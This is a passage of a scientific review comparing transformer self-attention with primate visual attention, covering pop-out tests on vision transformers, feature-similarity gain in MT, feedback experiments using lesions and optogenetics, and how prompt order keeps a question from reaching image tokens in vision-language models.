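Mehrani and Tsotsos explained these failures by equating self-attention with relaxation labeling, a computer vision technique from the 1970s. Each position in an image starts with a tentative label, such as "vertical edge". The algorithm adjusts each label towards those of compatible neighbors and repeats this until the labels are consistent. In their account, a token's state is its label, the dot product of query and key measures compatibility, and each layer performs one round of adjustment. Tokens that start out similar become more similar, so self-attention groups tokens rather than selecting the ones that stand out.

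A small calculation shows why grouping would hide a singleton. Suppose a grid has 48 red items and one green one, each item is a single token, and every token gives three times as much weight to an item of its own color as to one of the other color. A red token then gives the green item a weight of 1/145, or 0.7%. The green token gives itself 3/51, or 5.9%, and gets the other 94% of its input from red items. Averaged over all 49 tokens, the green item receives 0.8% of the weight, against 2.1% for each red one.

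If tokens instead gave three times as much weight to items of the *other* color, the green item would receive 5.8% and each red one 2.0%. The softmax is the same in both cases, so whether a singleton gets more or less weight than the other items depends on which pairs of tokens the learned query and key matrices give high scores. The dot product measures how similar a query is to a key, but the two come from different matrices, so two tokens can have a high score without being similar.

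Pan and colleagues examined those matrices directly. The score that token $x_i$ gives to token $x_j$ depends only on the product $W_q^\top W_k$ of the query and key matrices. Singular value decomposition, a standard way to break a matrix into simple parts, turns the score into a sum:

$$x_i^\top W_q^\top W_k\, x_j=\sum_n \sigma_n\,(x_i^\top u_n)(v_n^\top x_j)$$

Each term, or mode, pairs one direction $u_n$ in the receiving token with one direction $v_n$ in the token it draws on, and $\sigma_n$ is the strength of the pairing. If $u_n$ and $v_n$ point the same way, tokens attend to others that share the feature. If they are at right angles, a token with one feature attends to tokens with a different one. Pan and colleagues measured the angle by its cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for a right angle, and averaged over modes with the strengths as weights:

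$$\cos_{avg}=\sum_n \frac{\sigma_n}{\sum_m \sigma_m}\cos(u_n,v_n)$$

Across 16 models from six families, the average was high in early layers and tended to fall in later ones. In some models it reached zero in the middle layers. The grouping account therefore fits the early layers much better than the late ones. Some individual modes linked parts of an object, or the foreground with the background. An earlier version of the paper points out that token states in these models tend to resemble one another to begin with. Taking that as the baseline reduces the apparent preference for similar tokens, but the trend across layers remains.

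Pan and colleagues also returned to the O3 photographs to examine the attention weights of individual patches. They chose one patch on the target and one on a distractor, and measured how much of each patch's attention went to the same kind of object, the other kind and the background. In most models, attention in the early layers went mainly to the same kind of object, and the share for other objects or the background grew with depth. Part of this growth might reflect attention spreading out, since a large background would receive most of the attention if it were spread evenly across the image. The decomposition avoids this problem because it doesn't use images.

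SimMIM, a model that learns by reconstructing the pixels of hidden patches, attended more to similar tokens in its last layers, but no longer did so after further training to classify images. Pan and colleagues suggest that filling in a missing patch requires neighboring tokens to be consistent, while naming a scene requires information from its different parts. This explanation is plausible, and comparing one model before and after further training supports it better than comparing separate models would.

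A high score can come from a patch's position as well as from similarity of content. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) splits each token's state into an overall average, a part that depends only on the patch's position, and a remainder that holds the content of the particular image. Each score can then be divided into matches between content and content, content and position, and position and position. Over 5,000 images, matches between content and content dominated in both a ViT trained on labels and DINOv2, which was trained without them. DINOv2 relied more than the label-trained ViT on matches between content and position. Some heads specialized in position alone and could give a patch high weight because of where it is, whether or not anything unusual is there.

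### Models that learn without labels

Most of the models of 2023 had learned from labeled images, and later work indicates that this matters. In *Emergence of human-like attention and distinct head clusters in self-supervised vision transformers*, Yamamoto, Akahoshi and Kitazawa (2025) trained 36 vision transformers on the same 1.28 million photographs. Half learned to predict labels, and the other half used DINO, a self-supervised method, which needs no labels. In DINO, a "student" network sees small and large crops of a photograph and learns to match the output of a "teacher" network that sees only the large ones. The teacher's parameters are a running average of the student's.

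Yamamoto and colleagues defined a head's "gaze" as the patch to which the class token gave the most weight, and compared it with the eye movements of people watching the same film clips. The DINO models' gaze was much closer to people's than that of label-trained models of the same design. The 12-layer DINO models were the only group whose distance from typical adult gaze did not differ significantly from that of the adults themselves ($p=0.10$). This result somewhat overstates the resemblance because it uses only the five best heads of each model, and the lack of a significant difference doesn't establish that there is none. The resemblance was weaker for cartoons, and weaker still for nature films.

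The 144 heads in the layers whose attention most resembled human gaze fell into three clusters: 24 gave most weight to faces, 92 to whole figures and 28 to the background. The face heads' attention peaked on a face about 92% of the time, compared with 65% for adult viewers, so these heads did not simply reproduce human gaze.

To check whether these heads did more than detect faces, Yamamoto and colleagues showed the DINO models five artificial displays. In four, an item differed in color, size, shape or orientation, and in the fifth, a square differed from its surroundings only in the direction of its hatching. The face heads singled out the odd region in all five, while a classic salience model that computes contrast in simple features missed the hatched square. Yamamoto and colleagues attributed the contrasting negative result of 2023 to training with labels.

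Their evidence does not isolate training as the cause. They used class-token weights from selected groups of heads, whereas Mehrani and Tsotsos had used outputs without the class token, averaged over channels. They also showed no maps for the five displays from their label-trained models, although they had 18 such models. The 2023 tests had already included BEiT, which is first trained without labels to fill in hidden patches. BEiT mostly failed too, though two of its versions were the only exceptions on the photographs, and its maps changed greatly with training.

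Similarity to human gaze and sensitivity to pop-out turn out to be separate properties. Yamamoto and colleagues also tested three networks trained on human eye movements to predict gaze. These networks matched human gaze well on the films but missed the odd items in the artificial displays. The classic salience model did the reverse on most of the material.

A third property is whether the regions with high weight help to identify the image. In *A Saccade-inspired Approach to Image Classification using Vision Transformer Attention Maps*, Dallain, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) showed a classifier photographs a few patches at a time, in the order set by DINO's class-token weights. Accuracy rose faster than with random regions, and was about five percentage points higher than with regions chosen by the classic salience model or by UNISAL, a network that predicts human gaze better than DINO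 does. They concluded that the maps' usefulness did not come from a greater likeness to human viewing.

Researchers have also repeated the pop-out test on models that answer in words. *Vision-Language Models Can't See the Obvious* added written instructions to the P3 and O3 images and found that leading models of mid-2025 often failed to report the feature that made an item stand out. A wrong answer could come from the image encoder, the language model or the connection between them, so the test provides little evidence about self-attention in particular.

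Yamamoto and colleagues go beyond salience and argue that the class token provides a kind of top-down attention, because it sends queries to all the patches and gathers their values. They answer the objection that the class token sends nothing back to earlier layers by arguing that top-down signals in the brain may not need to return as far as V1 either. That may be right for some tasks, but the class token's query still comes from the image rather than from a goal.

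### How the choice of measurement can decide the result

The positive and negative findings might both be correct, since they concern different quantities. An experimenter has to make several choices to get something like a salience map from a transformer, and each choice can produce a pass or fail that misrepresents the model as a whole.

The result of a test can depend on which layer is examined. Mehrani and Tsotsos found the best detection in early layers of the ViT, while Yamamoto and colleagues found the most human-like heads of 12-layer DINO models in layers 9 and 10. Dallain and colleagues found that the first layer of DINO guided the classifier worse than random choice, and that guidance improved sharply after the third. Testing only the first or only the last layer could therefore miss a model's ability to detect singletons in other layers. Searching all the layers and reporting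 the best one could credit a model with this ability when it doesn't have it.

The 12-layer models of Yamamoto and colleagues have 72 heads each. If every head picked one of 49 items at random, the probability that at least one head hit the target would be $1-(48/49)^{72}$, or 77%. Finding a head that marks the odd item in one display is therefore almost no evidence that self-attention picks out what stands out. Yamamoto and colleagues largely avoided this problem because they grouped the heads by their behavior on films before showing the models the artificial displays. Picking one head in advance can make a model fail the test wrongly, for instance if that head is a background head.

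**Weights or outputs.** The output at a patch shows what that patch has gathered, not how much other tokens draw on it. The class token could give 90% of its weight to a singleton while the output at the singleton's position was unremarkable, and the 2023 maps would then wrongly indicate a failure. Outputs can also produce false positives, since the map of a channel that encodes redness will peak at a red singleton even when self-attention has selected nothing. Feature maps have the same problem, which might explain why color targets were the easiest. Weights can also mislead, since a token that receives a large weight can contribute little if its value vector is small.

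Averaging attention weights across heads can hide a target that one head clearly found. Suppose one head gives the target a weight of 0.30 and a background patch 0.02, while five other heads give the target 0.01 and that patch 0.10. The averages are 0.058 for the target and 0.087 for the patch, so the model fails. Taking the maximum across heads, as Dallain and colleagues did, would make the model pass, but it would also let a single erratic head produce a pass. Averaging over output channels adds another problem, because channels can be negative. If a target raises one channel by 3 and lowers another by 3, the mean change is zero and the target disappears from the map, even if it is highly distinctive to later layers.

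The baseline needs to be chosen as carefully as the map. When Dallain and colleagues gave a different classifier a single small crop of each photograph, crops chosen by the classic salience model gave better results than random crops but worse results than a crop from the center. Photographers tend to put their subject in the center, so an attention head that always favored the center could seem to pick out what stands out. Placing targets at random positions, as in P3, guards against this.

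A stricter test would run the label-trained and DINO models of Yamamoto and colleagues on all of P3 and examine both weights and outputs. It would use half of the images to choose the layer and head, and the other half to score them. It would also swap the colors, because a head that merely prefers red could find a red item among green ones but not a green item among red ones.

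## How goals change responses in the visual cortex, and how to show that feedback does it

Unlike pop-out, a search for a particular object depends on a goal. Experimenters can reveal the goal's effect by changing only the animal's instructions, but finding its source is harder, because an electrode in a visual area records the same extra spikes whether the cause is in the frontal cortex, in neighboring neurons of the same area, or below the cortex.

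### The feature-similarity rule

Most neurons in area MT prefer one direction of motion and respond least to the opposite direction. In *Feature-Based Attention Increases the Selectivity of Population Responses in Primate Visual Cortex*, Martinez-Trujillo and Treue (2004) followed up their 1999 discovery that a goal can change these neurons' responses without a shift in spatial attention. In the 1999 experiment, a monkey attended to a patch of moving dots on one side of the screen. A second patch, which the monkey could ignore, lay in the neuron's receptive field on the other side and moved in the neuron's preferred direction. The neuron fired about 13% more when the attended dots also moved in its preferred direction than when they moved in the opposite direction.

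From this they proposed the feature-similarity gain model, in which a neuron's gain depends on how similar the attended feature is to the neuron's preferred feature, whatever stimulus is driving the neuron. But the result also fitted a simpler rule, feature matching, in which a response rises whenever the stimulus in the receptive field matches the attended one. The two rules make different predictions when the ignored dots move in the anti-preferred direction and the monkey attends to that same direction. Feature matching predicts a stronger response because the two stimuli match, while the feature-similarity gain model predicts a weaker one because the attended direction is opposite to the neuron's preference.

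Martinez-Trujillo and Treue therefore recorded from 135 MT neurons in two macaques while the ignored dots moved in either direction. The table gives the response when the monkey attended to the same direction as the ignored dots, divided by the response when it attended to the opposite direction.

| Ignored dots in the receptive field | Feature matching predicts | Feature similarity predicts | Measured average |
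|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred direction | above 1 | above 1 | 1.12 |
| Anti-preferred direction | above 1 | below 1 | 0.87 |

The second row favors feature similarity and shows that the effect is a true gain. When the monkey switched its attention from the anti-preferred to the preferred direction, the response rose by 12% if the ignored dots drove the neuron strongly and by 13% if they drove it weakly. The second row is harder to interpret, though, because anti-preferred motion pushes some MT neurons below their resting rate. Only 13 neurons clearly fired above their resting rate for anti-preferred motion. They showed the same pattern, but with so few cells the effect for that motion wasn't statistically significant.

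A second experiment tested twelve directions and compared each response with a neutral condition, in which the monkey watched a small square at the center of the screen. If $\Delta$ is the angle in degrees between the attended direction and the neuron's preferred one, the average gain was roughly

$$g(\Delta)\approx 1.06-0.00083\,\Delta$$

The measured effects were small. On average, responses rose by 7% at 0 degrees, did not change at around 90 degrees and fell by 12% at 180 degrees. In the 1999 recordings, moving spatial attention into the receptive field added about 10%, and the two kinds of attention together added about 25%.

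A small gain that differs from neuron to neuron still makes the population more selective. Suppose that, in response to upward motion, a neuron that prefers upward motion fires 50 spikes a second and one that prefers downward motion fires 10. Attention to upward motion changes these rates to 53.5 and 8.8. The ratio between them rises by 22%, from 5 to 6.1, which is close to the median increase of 20% that Martinez-Trujillo and Treue reported. While the monkey attends to upward motion, each neuron multiplies its responses to all directions by its own constant factor, so neither becomes more finely tuned.

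The gain also reaches neurons whose receptive fields are far from the attended stimulus. The two patches were 10 to 25 degrees apart, in opposite halves of the visual field. Each half projects to the opposite side of the brain, so information about the attended direction had to cross between hemispheres. This spread is useful in a search, when the animal doesn't yet know where the target is. Competition within a receptive field doesn't explain the spread, because the receptive field contained only one stimulus in this experiment.

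### Gain that peaks away from the target

The neurons that prefer the target's own feature don't always gain most from attention, although the feature-similarity rule predicts that they should. Kozyrev, Daliri and colleagues (2019) reported this in *Strategic deployment of feature-based attentional gain in primate visual cortex*, using the same recordings as Li and colleagues. A cue directed the monkey to one of two patches of moving dots in an MT neuron's receptive field. Attention to one patch raised the neural response to it relative to the other by 26% on average, but the enhancement was strongest in neurons that preferred directions to one side of the target's.

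To describe this, Kozyrev and colleagues multiplied the neutral response of a neuron with preferred direction $x$ by a gain that falls off steadily from a peak:

$$R_{\text{attended}}(x)=R_{\text{neutral}}(x)\,\big(\gamma-\kappa\,|x-\xi|\big)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the highest gain, $\kappa$ is how fast the gain falls, and $\xi$ is the direction at which it peaks. The original rule fixes $\xi$ at the target's direction. The rule fitted the 89 analyzed neurons significantly better when $\xi$ could vary, even after a penalty for the extra parameter. On average, the gain peaked about 42 degrees from the target, on the side away from the distractor.

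Kozyrev and colleagues attribute this to the monkey's task, which was to detect a brief change in the target's motion. A neuron that prefers the target's exact direction is at the flat top of its tuning curve, where a small turn barely alters its firing. For example, a neuron might have a peak rate of 50 spikes a second and a bell-shaped tuning curve with a standard deviation of 45 degrees, the typical width in these recordings. If it prefers the dots' original direction and they turn by 10 degrees, its rate falls by only 1.2 spikes a second. If it prefers a direction 45 degrees away and the dots turn by 10 degrees towards that direction, its rate rises by 6.6 spikes a second. Boosting neurons of the second kind would make the turn easier to detect.

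But the turns in this task were 45 degrees, and the advantage nearly disappears for turns that large. The first neuron's rate would fall by about 20 spikes, and the second neuron's would rise by about 20 or fall by about 24, depending on which way the dots turned. In roughly a third of the data, the monkey had to detect a change in speed instead of direction, and the results were no different. Both facts weaken the case that the monkeys had found the best way to allocate gain for the task.

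There is better evidence that the peak reflects something about the monkey's state in a given session rather than a fixed property of each neuron. Kozyrev and colleagues sorted 74 neurons into three clusters by the location of the peak: 30 near the target, 27 on the side away from the distractor and 17 on the side towards it. Of 13 pairs of neurons recorded at the same time, 7 fell in the same cluster, 6 fell in neighboring clusters and none were split between the two extreme clusters, which is more agreement than expected by chance. Performance seemed to improve as the peak moved away from the distractor, but the differences were not significant. Anyone looking for a goal's effect in a model should therefore measure all the units, because those that respond best to the target may not be the ones that change most.

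### Feedback that modulates and feedback that drives

A gain implies a particular kind of feedback. Let $D$ be the response that the stimulus alone would produce and $F$ the strength of the feedback. Modulatory feedback multiplies the response and driving feedback adds to it:

$$r_{\text{modulatory}}=D(1+F), \qquad r_{\text{driving}}=D+F$$

One stimulus isn't enough to distinguish modulatory from driving feedback. If $D$ is 40 spikes a second, modulatory feedback of 0.25 and driving feedback of 10 both raise the response to 50. With a faint stimulus that draws 8 spikes a second, the response is 10 with modulatory feedback and 18 with driving feedback. With no stimulus, it is 0 with modulatory feedback and 10 with driving feedback. The difference also matters for perception, because modulatory feedback can strengthen the evidence for a red object that is present, whereas driving feedback could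 produce similar activity when no red object is there.

Van Kerkoerle, Self and Roelfsema (2017), in *Layer-specificity in the effects of attention and working memory on activity*, compared responses in V1 with and without a stimulus in the neurons' receptive field. Two monkeys looked at a central point and had to work out which of several curves was connected to it. The piece of curve in the receptive field stayed the same, while a change elsewhere in the image determined whether it belonged to the relevant curve or to a distractor. The neurons fired more when it belonged to the relevant curve. When the curve passed just beside the receptive field, its relevance made no detectable difference, as one would expect if the feedback is modulatory.

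In another version of the task, the curves vanished after 150 milliseconds and the monkey had to rely on memory for the next 600. Firing gradually declined but stayed higher where the relevant curve had been. A purely modulatory signal would have had little to act on except the neurons' resting activity and the fading response. Flashing a checkerboard over the same place eliminated the difference, but it returned about 200 milliseconds after the checkerboard disappeared. The most natural explanation is that activity elsewhere in the brain restored it, although van Kerkoerle and colleagues note that their task can't distinguish a memory held in V1 from the influence of one held elsewhere.

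They also estimated the electrical currents entering cells at their synapses, where neurons receive input. The currents linked to the relevant curve were about equally large whether the curve was visible or remembered, but the difference in firing was larger when it was visible. The same feedback thus seems to produce more spikes when a stimulus is also driving the cells. Together with the rise in firing that Reynolds and colleagues saw before any stimulus appeared, this result supports calling cortical feedback mostly, but not purely, modulatory.

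In *A Feedback Model of Attention Explains the Diverse Effects of Attention*, Miconi and VanRullen (2016) showed that modulatory feedback can reproduce several effects of attention. Their model has two layers of cells that each prefer one orientation. Cells in a layer inhibit their close neighbors, and the upper layer sends multiplicative feedback to the lower one. Miconi and VanRullen applied attention only to the upper layer, because the frontal eye field has strong connections to V4 but not to V1. The largest effect of attention was 51% in the upper layer and 7% in the lower one, which resembles the stronger effects experimenters find in higher visual areas. The model also reproduced biased competition and the feature-similarity rule.

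A model with feedback also accounts for how attention shifts a neuron's receptive field towards the attended place, which is hard to get from the upper layer alone. If attention only boosted some upper cells, those cells would inhibit their neighbors most when a stimulus was near the attended place, and the neighbors' receptive fields would move away from it. With feedback, the boost also reaches lower cells near the attended place, which then excite more of the upper cells, so receptive fields move towards it. This is a reason to expect feedback between visual areas, but a model can fit known effects without showing that the brain produces them in the same way.

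### When and where the change appears

A signal that has to travel up through the visual areas and back should be absent from the first spikes in V1. Van Kerkoerle and colleagues recorded the same initial response to the relevant curve and the distractor, but between 200 and 750 milliseconds after the image appeared, the relevant curve evoked more activity at every site in both monkeys. Activity across the layers on a single trial predicted which curve was in the receptive field 78% of the time in one monkey and 66% in the other, compared with 50% for guessing. Miconi and VanRullen cite recordings in which attention altered responses first in V4, then in V2 and last in V1, the reverse of the order in which these areas respond to a new image.

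Late modulation is weaker evidence for feedback than it seems. The monkeys couldn't know which curve mattered until they had seen the image, so part of the delay is the time they needed to find out. If a cue had told them in advance where to attend, a top-down signal could have been in place before the image arrived, and even the first spikes might have changed. Signals that spread sideways through V1 by horizontal connections would also arrive late. Late changes also aren't unique to attention, since excitatory neurons in the macaque visual cortex develop selectivity for complex shapes gradually.

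The wiring of the cortex's six layers provides a second clue. Input from earlier stages arrives mainly in layer 4, while feedback to V1 tends to end in the layers above and below it. Van Kerkoerle and colleagues recorded from all depths of V1 at once, using a probe with contacts every tenth of a millimeter. The difference between responses to the relevant curve and the distractor was weakest in layer 4 and stronger in the superficial and deep layers. The additional synaptic current entered the superficial layers and layer 5, where feedback fibers end.

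V4 shows a similar pattern. *Distinct feedforward and feedback pathways for cell-type specific attention effects* reports that attention raised firing first and most strongly in the superficial layers of V4, with no significant early effect in the input layer. Attention also changed how V4 neurons synchronized with fast rhythms in V1, but this effect was prominent in the input layer and did not correlate with the rise in firing. Attention therefore appears to affect feedforward communication too, through a separate mechanism.

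Experimenters can't tell from the layer alone which area sent the signal, because horizontal connections also contribute to activity outside layer 4, and several higher areas send feedback to the same layers. To determine whether a higher area causes the change, they have to interfere with that area.

### Stimulating the frontal eye field

In 2003 Moore and Armstrong recorded from single neurons in V4 while passing a current into the frontal eye field that was too weak to move the eyes. A stronger current at the same site makes the eyes jump to a particular location, and they used this to identify which part of the visual field the site represented. *Playing the electric light orchestra* recounts that V4 neurons responded more strongly to a preferred stimulus if their receptive fields matched that location, and that responses fell if they didn't. Weak stimulation also helped monkeys detect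 the dimming of a target in the matching location.

The match between locations makes this persuasive, because a current that merely made the animal more alert should have raised responses everywhere. The experiment shows that activity in the frontal eye field can produce changes like those of attention, but it doesn't establish that natural attention works this way. An electric current doesn't reproduce an area's normal firing pattern, and its effects can reach V4 through other regions. Removing or silencing the supposed source tests whether natural attention needs it.

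### Removing the feedback

In *Lesions of prefrontal cortex reduce attentional modulation of neuronal responses and synchrony* (2014), Gregoriou, Rossi and colleagues removed the lateral prefrontal cortex, including the frontal eye field, from one hemisphere in each of two macaques. They also cut the main connections between the hemispheres, so V4 on the damaged side could no longer get signals from the intact frontal cortex. They used V4 on the other side for comparison. The damage reduced the effect of attention on V4 firing by about 40%, according to Hüer, Saxena and Treue (2024) in *Pathway-selective optogenetics reveals the functional anatomy of top–down attentional modulation*.

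The frontal cortex is therefore one cause of the gain, though apparently not the only one. Lesions provide limited evidence, however, because they affect every region that received signals from the missing tissue, and the brain has time to compensate for the loss. Optogenetics is much more selective. A virus carries the gene for a light-sensitive protein into neurons, and light of the right color then silences them. If experimenters inject the virus into a higher area and shine the light on a lower one, they silence mainly the fibers that run from the higher area to the lower one, for a fraction of a second, and leave other inputs alone.

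In *Suppressing feedback signals to visual cortex abolishes attentional modulation*, Debes and Dragoi (2023) used this method on the fibers from V4 to V1. Monkeys attended to stimuli on one side of the screen and ignored those on the other, with the sides swapping repeatedly. Silencing the fibers lowered the gain of single V1 neurons and made the stimulus harder to read from V1 population activity. These effects carried forward to V4. Within V1, they were mainly in the superficial layers, where feedback fibers are plentiful, which also points to this pathway.

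*Debes, Dragoi publish work on optogenetic control of brain circuits in Science* (Petrowski, 2023), a university announcement, describes the effects as modest in individual cells and highly significant in large populations. This is compatible with the word "abolishes" in the paper's title, because attention changes V1 firing only slightly, so even losing that change completely is a small effect. Small changes in each neuron can add up when later areas combine the activity of thousands. Because V4 is itself a visual area, the experiment establishes only the last step of the route and doesn't show where the goal comes from.

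A drop in V1 activity is also not enough to show that attention has gone. *Top-down feedback controls spatial summation and response amplitude in primate visual cortex* reports that silencing feedback from V2 enlarged V1 receptive fields, reduced responses to small stimuli and increased responses to somewhat larger ones. Feedback evidently helps to set the ordinary properties of V1 neurons, so researchers need to compare responses to attended and unattended stimuli with the feedback on and off.

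Hüer and colleagues made that comparison for the fibers that run from the frontal eye field to MT. Two monkeys saw two dot patterns on opposite sides of the screen and watched one of them for a change of direction. One pattern lay in the receptive field of an MT neuron. On some trials, a laser silenced the frontal fibers near that neuron, starting 300 milliseconds after the patterns appeared.

Attention to the pattern in the receptive field raised the median response by 19.4% without the laser and by 13.6% with it, a reduction of about 30% in the effect of attention. Silencing the fibers lowered firing by 2.1% when the monkey attended to the receptive field and raised it by 3.4% when the monkey attended elsewhere. Average firing over both conditions barely changed, from 64.1 to 64.8 spikes a second. If the laser had only heated the tissue or weakened the neurons' visual input, firing should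 have changed in the same direction in both conditions. This indicates that the frontal eye field both boosts the response to an attended stimulus and suppresses the response to an ignored one.

The size of the reduction is less certain than its direction. The analysis included only the 118 of 138 neurons whose responses increased with attention. If Hüer and colleagues selected these neurons using the trials without the laser, chance variation would have inflated the measured effect of attention on those trials and exaggerated the reduction. But the virus probably missed some of the fibers and the light didn't fully silence the rest, so the direct path's true contribution could be larger than 30%. Hüer and colleagues argue that indirect routes from the frontal eye field matter little, because silencing the direct path had nearly as large an effect as removing the whole lateral prefrontal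 cortex. That comparison is loose, because one result is the effect of a brief intervention on MT and the other is the effect of permanent damage on V4.

Feature-based gain appears to have a different source. Inactivating the ventral prearcuate area impairs a monkey's search for a target. It also eliminates or greatly reduces the effect of feature-based attention in V4, while the effect of spatial attention remains. This fits the division of labor that Paneri and Gregoriou described.

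Feedback from different frontal regions can have opposing effects in mice. Åhrlund-Richter, Osako and colleagues (2025) traced fibers to V1 from two parts of the mouse prefrontal cortex. Feedback from the anterior cingulate area improved the encoding of visual stimuli, depending on the animal's arousal and the stimulus's contrast, while feedback from the orbitofrontal cortex reduced the encoding of high-contrast stimuli. Such signals change with the animal's state as well as its goals. The result doesn't transfer directly to primates, whose frontal eye field acts on V4 and MT. *The Functional Role of Anatomical Feedback Connections in Visual Attention*, the dissertation behind the V4 experiment, notes that findings in mice have not always carried over to humans, presumably because the anatomy is so different.

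### Impaired attention with normal gain

These results show that feedback contributes to the gain, but not that the gain makes an animal better at responding to attended things. The most serious evidence against that assumption comes from the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps to direct the eyes and also contributes to covert attention. In *Attention deficits without cortical neuronal deficits*, Zénon and Krauzlis (2012) used a drug to temporarily inactivate part of the colliculus while monkeys watched for a change of motion at a cued location. At the same time, they recorded from MT and from MST, the next area along the motion pathway.

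They expected the colliculus to work through the visual cortex, in which case inactivating it should have weakened the cortical gain. The monkeys did become much worse at the task in the affected part of the visual field, but neurons in MT and MST still responded more strongly to attended stimuli, by as much as before. An experimenter who looked only at these neurons would have concluded that attention was working normally.

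Bollimunta, Bogadhi and Krauzlis (2018) also found the deficit in *Comparing frontal eye field and superior colliculus contributions to covert spatial attention*. They inactivated each structure in monkeys that performed a similar task. Because the two structures differ in size and shape, equal doses might not have had equal effects, so they used the accompanying changes in eye movements to compare the strength of the inactivations. Inactivating either structure could impair attention, but with the colliculus the impairment appeared when eye movements had changed only half as much as with the frontal eye field. The frontal eye field was thus less critical for performance, even though it is the structure with the best evidence of control over cortical gain.

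The reverse result, a drop in gain with no change in behavior, would complete the case against equating gain with attention, and some evidence points that way. In the experiment of Hüer and colleagues, the laser reduced the gain by nearly a third but left the monkeys' hit rate at about 76%. After the V4 experiment appeared, Lindsay publicly asked Debes how attentional modulation could fall so sharply without affecting behavior. But this half of the argument is much weaker. Hüer and colleagues silenced fibers around only a few of the many neurons that represent the stimulus, so the monkeys may have had plenty of unaffected neurons to rely on. The task was also easy, with the two patterns far apart, and the experiment was not designed to detect small changes in performance.

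According to Guarino (2018), in *Krauzlis' Strange Inversion of Reasoning*, Krauzlis concludes from the colliculus work that attention is an effect of the brain's selection processes, not their cause. On this view, higher cortical gain is one consequence of the brain settling on what matters for behavior, not the step that determines which stimulus it acts on.

*Attention-related modulation of caudate neurons depends on superior colliculus activity* provides a possible mechanism. The caudate is part of the basal ganglia, a group of deep brain structures that help select actions. Some of its neurons also respond differently when the monkey attends to different places, and in two macaques this difference depended on signals from the colliculus. The monkeys with an inactivated colliculus might therefore have had an intact signal in MT but no longer treated it as relevant to their response.

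Defenders of the cortical account can accept this and still hold that gain is important. Performance depends on both the quality of the visual signal and whether later stages use it, so damage to the later stages will impair behavior even if the signal is intact. On this view, the colliculus result shows that normal gain is not *sufficient* for attention, but gain may still help. Zénon and Krauzlis also recorded from only two areas, and other visual areas may have lost their attention effects.

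There is evidence that the visual cortex matters for performance too. *Microstimulation of visual area V4 improves visual stimulus detection* reports this improvement and cites earlier studies in which damage to V4 caused severe deficits in attention. Neither finding is decisive, because damage to V4 may disturb other regions, and stimulating it may add to the visual signal without involving attention. More direct evidence comes from silencing part of the lateral prefrontal cortex on both sides while a monkey attends to a feature, which reduces attentional modulation in MST and worsens performance. Even this doesn't show that the reduced modulation caused the errors, because the frontal cortex also influences decisions and actions by other routes.

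The evidence supports treating cortical gain as one part of attention, and top-down feedback as one cause of that gain. To show that gain improves performance, an experimenter would have to remove it across the whole representation of a stimulus, leave the colliculus and frontal cortex otherwise intact, and use a task hard enough for the loss to affect performance. The equivalent test is easier in an artificial network, because an experimenter can cancel a goal's effect in every unit of a chosen layer and measure how the output changes.

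## Finding goal signals and loops in a transformer

Neuroscientists have to silence nerve fibers to find out whether feedback changes responses in V4. A transformer's code specifies which signals can reach which tokens at each layer, so reading it rules out many routes. Researchers still need experiments to find out whether a model uses the remaining routes.

### Loops through text and loops through layers

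Within one forward pass, no later layer can affect an earlier one. But a language model runs a forward pass for every token it writes, and each token then becomes part of the input. *RI-Prune* (2026), a paper about models that answer questions about images, gives the probability of an answer $Y$ as

$$P(Y\mid S)=\prod_{i} P(y_i\mid S,\,y_{<i})$$

where $S$ is the input, $y_i$ is the answer's $i$-th token and $y_{<i}$ stands for all the answer tokens before it. The last layer's output therefore influences the first layer one pass later, which makes text generation recurrent.

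Models normally store the keys and values of earlier tokens and reuse them in later passes. This gives a model a memory, but it doesn't give later layers another way to influence earlier ones. When layer 3 processes a new token, it uses the keys and values that layer 3 computed for earlier tokens, and these depend only on layers 1 and 2. Whatever layer 30 computed can reach layer 3 only through the generated token. This route carries little information, because one choice among 100,000 possible tokens carries at most 17 bits, while the internal state behind it consists of thousands of numbers.

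A model can send more information back by writing more. *From generative AI to the brain* describes a chain of thought as the model adding its own thoughts to the user's prompt and then answering from the combined text. Suppose a model has to find the oldest person in a photograph and writes that it should compare the two people on the left. That sentence came from the last layer, states a goal, and can change the queries of every later token. It is the closest equivalent of a top-down signal in an ordinary language model, and some researchers want to monitor it because people can read it.

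The same essay points out that neuroscientists usually study the effects of top-down signals separately from the process that generates them, and argues that a full account of attention has to include the loop between the two. That loop is unusually easy to study in a chain of thought, because an experimenter can edit one sentence and see how the rest of the computation changes.

A model can also have a loop through its layers. An ordinary vision transformer applies a different block of weights at each layer, whereas a recurrent-depth model applies the same block repeatedly:

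$$x^t=F(x^{t-1}), \qquad t=1,\dots,T$$

Byra, Olszowiec and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Single-Block Recurrence in Vision Transformers for Image Recognition*, trained a vision transformer with one block that runs 12 times. It correctly identified the object in 77.9% of test photographs, compared with 78.9% for a standard 12-layer model, and had 8.6 million parameters instead of 86.6 million. A larger version came within 0.3 percentage points of its standard counterpart, but a version with shorter token vectors fell 10 points behind.

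The repeated block had different effects in different rounds. When Byra and colleagues stopped the model early, accuracy was low through about the first six rounds, then rose sharply with later stops. The class token's attention was most likely to peak on the object around the middle rounds and less likely to do so in the last rounds, even as accuracy kept rising.

This model has recurrence but no top-down signal in the sense used here, because its only input is the image and the loop itself doesn't supply a goal. A recurrent-depth model that also received a question could carry a goal from round to round.

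### Why a question may never reach the image

A vision-language model usually consists of an image encoder, a connector that turns the encoder's output into tokens, and a language model. *Text-Guided Semantic Image Encoder* (Thirukovalluru, Han and colleagues, 2025) says that developers usually train the encoder separately and that it processes the image without access to the question. The paper's example is a picture of a dog, some bushes and a man leaning on a fence. A standard encoder produces the same output whether the user asks what the man is leaning on or what color the dog is.

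The question can therefore have an effect only inside the language model. In some designs, text tokens get information from the image through cross-attention. The question then determines how much each patch contributes to the text, but cross-attention does not change the image tokens.

Other designs put image and text tokens into one sequence and apply a causal mask, like the one in the original transformer's decoder. *Listening makes Vision Clear for VLMs* (2026) describes the mask as adding $-\infty$ to the scores of all later tokens, which reduces their weights to zero. Prompt order therefore matters. *Direct Visual Grounding by Directing Attention of Visual Tokens* (2025) gives the typical order as system prompt, image, question. *Aligning What Vision-Language Models See and Perceive with Adaptive Information Flow* (2026) notes that this order prevents image tokens from benefiting from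 the question.

This holds at any depth. After the first layer, an image token contains information only from itself and earlier tokens, so it contains nothing from the question. The second layer combines only these states, so its output contains nothing from the question either, and the same is true of every later layer. Repeating the layers wouldn't change this, nor would a chain of thought, because the model writes it after the image.

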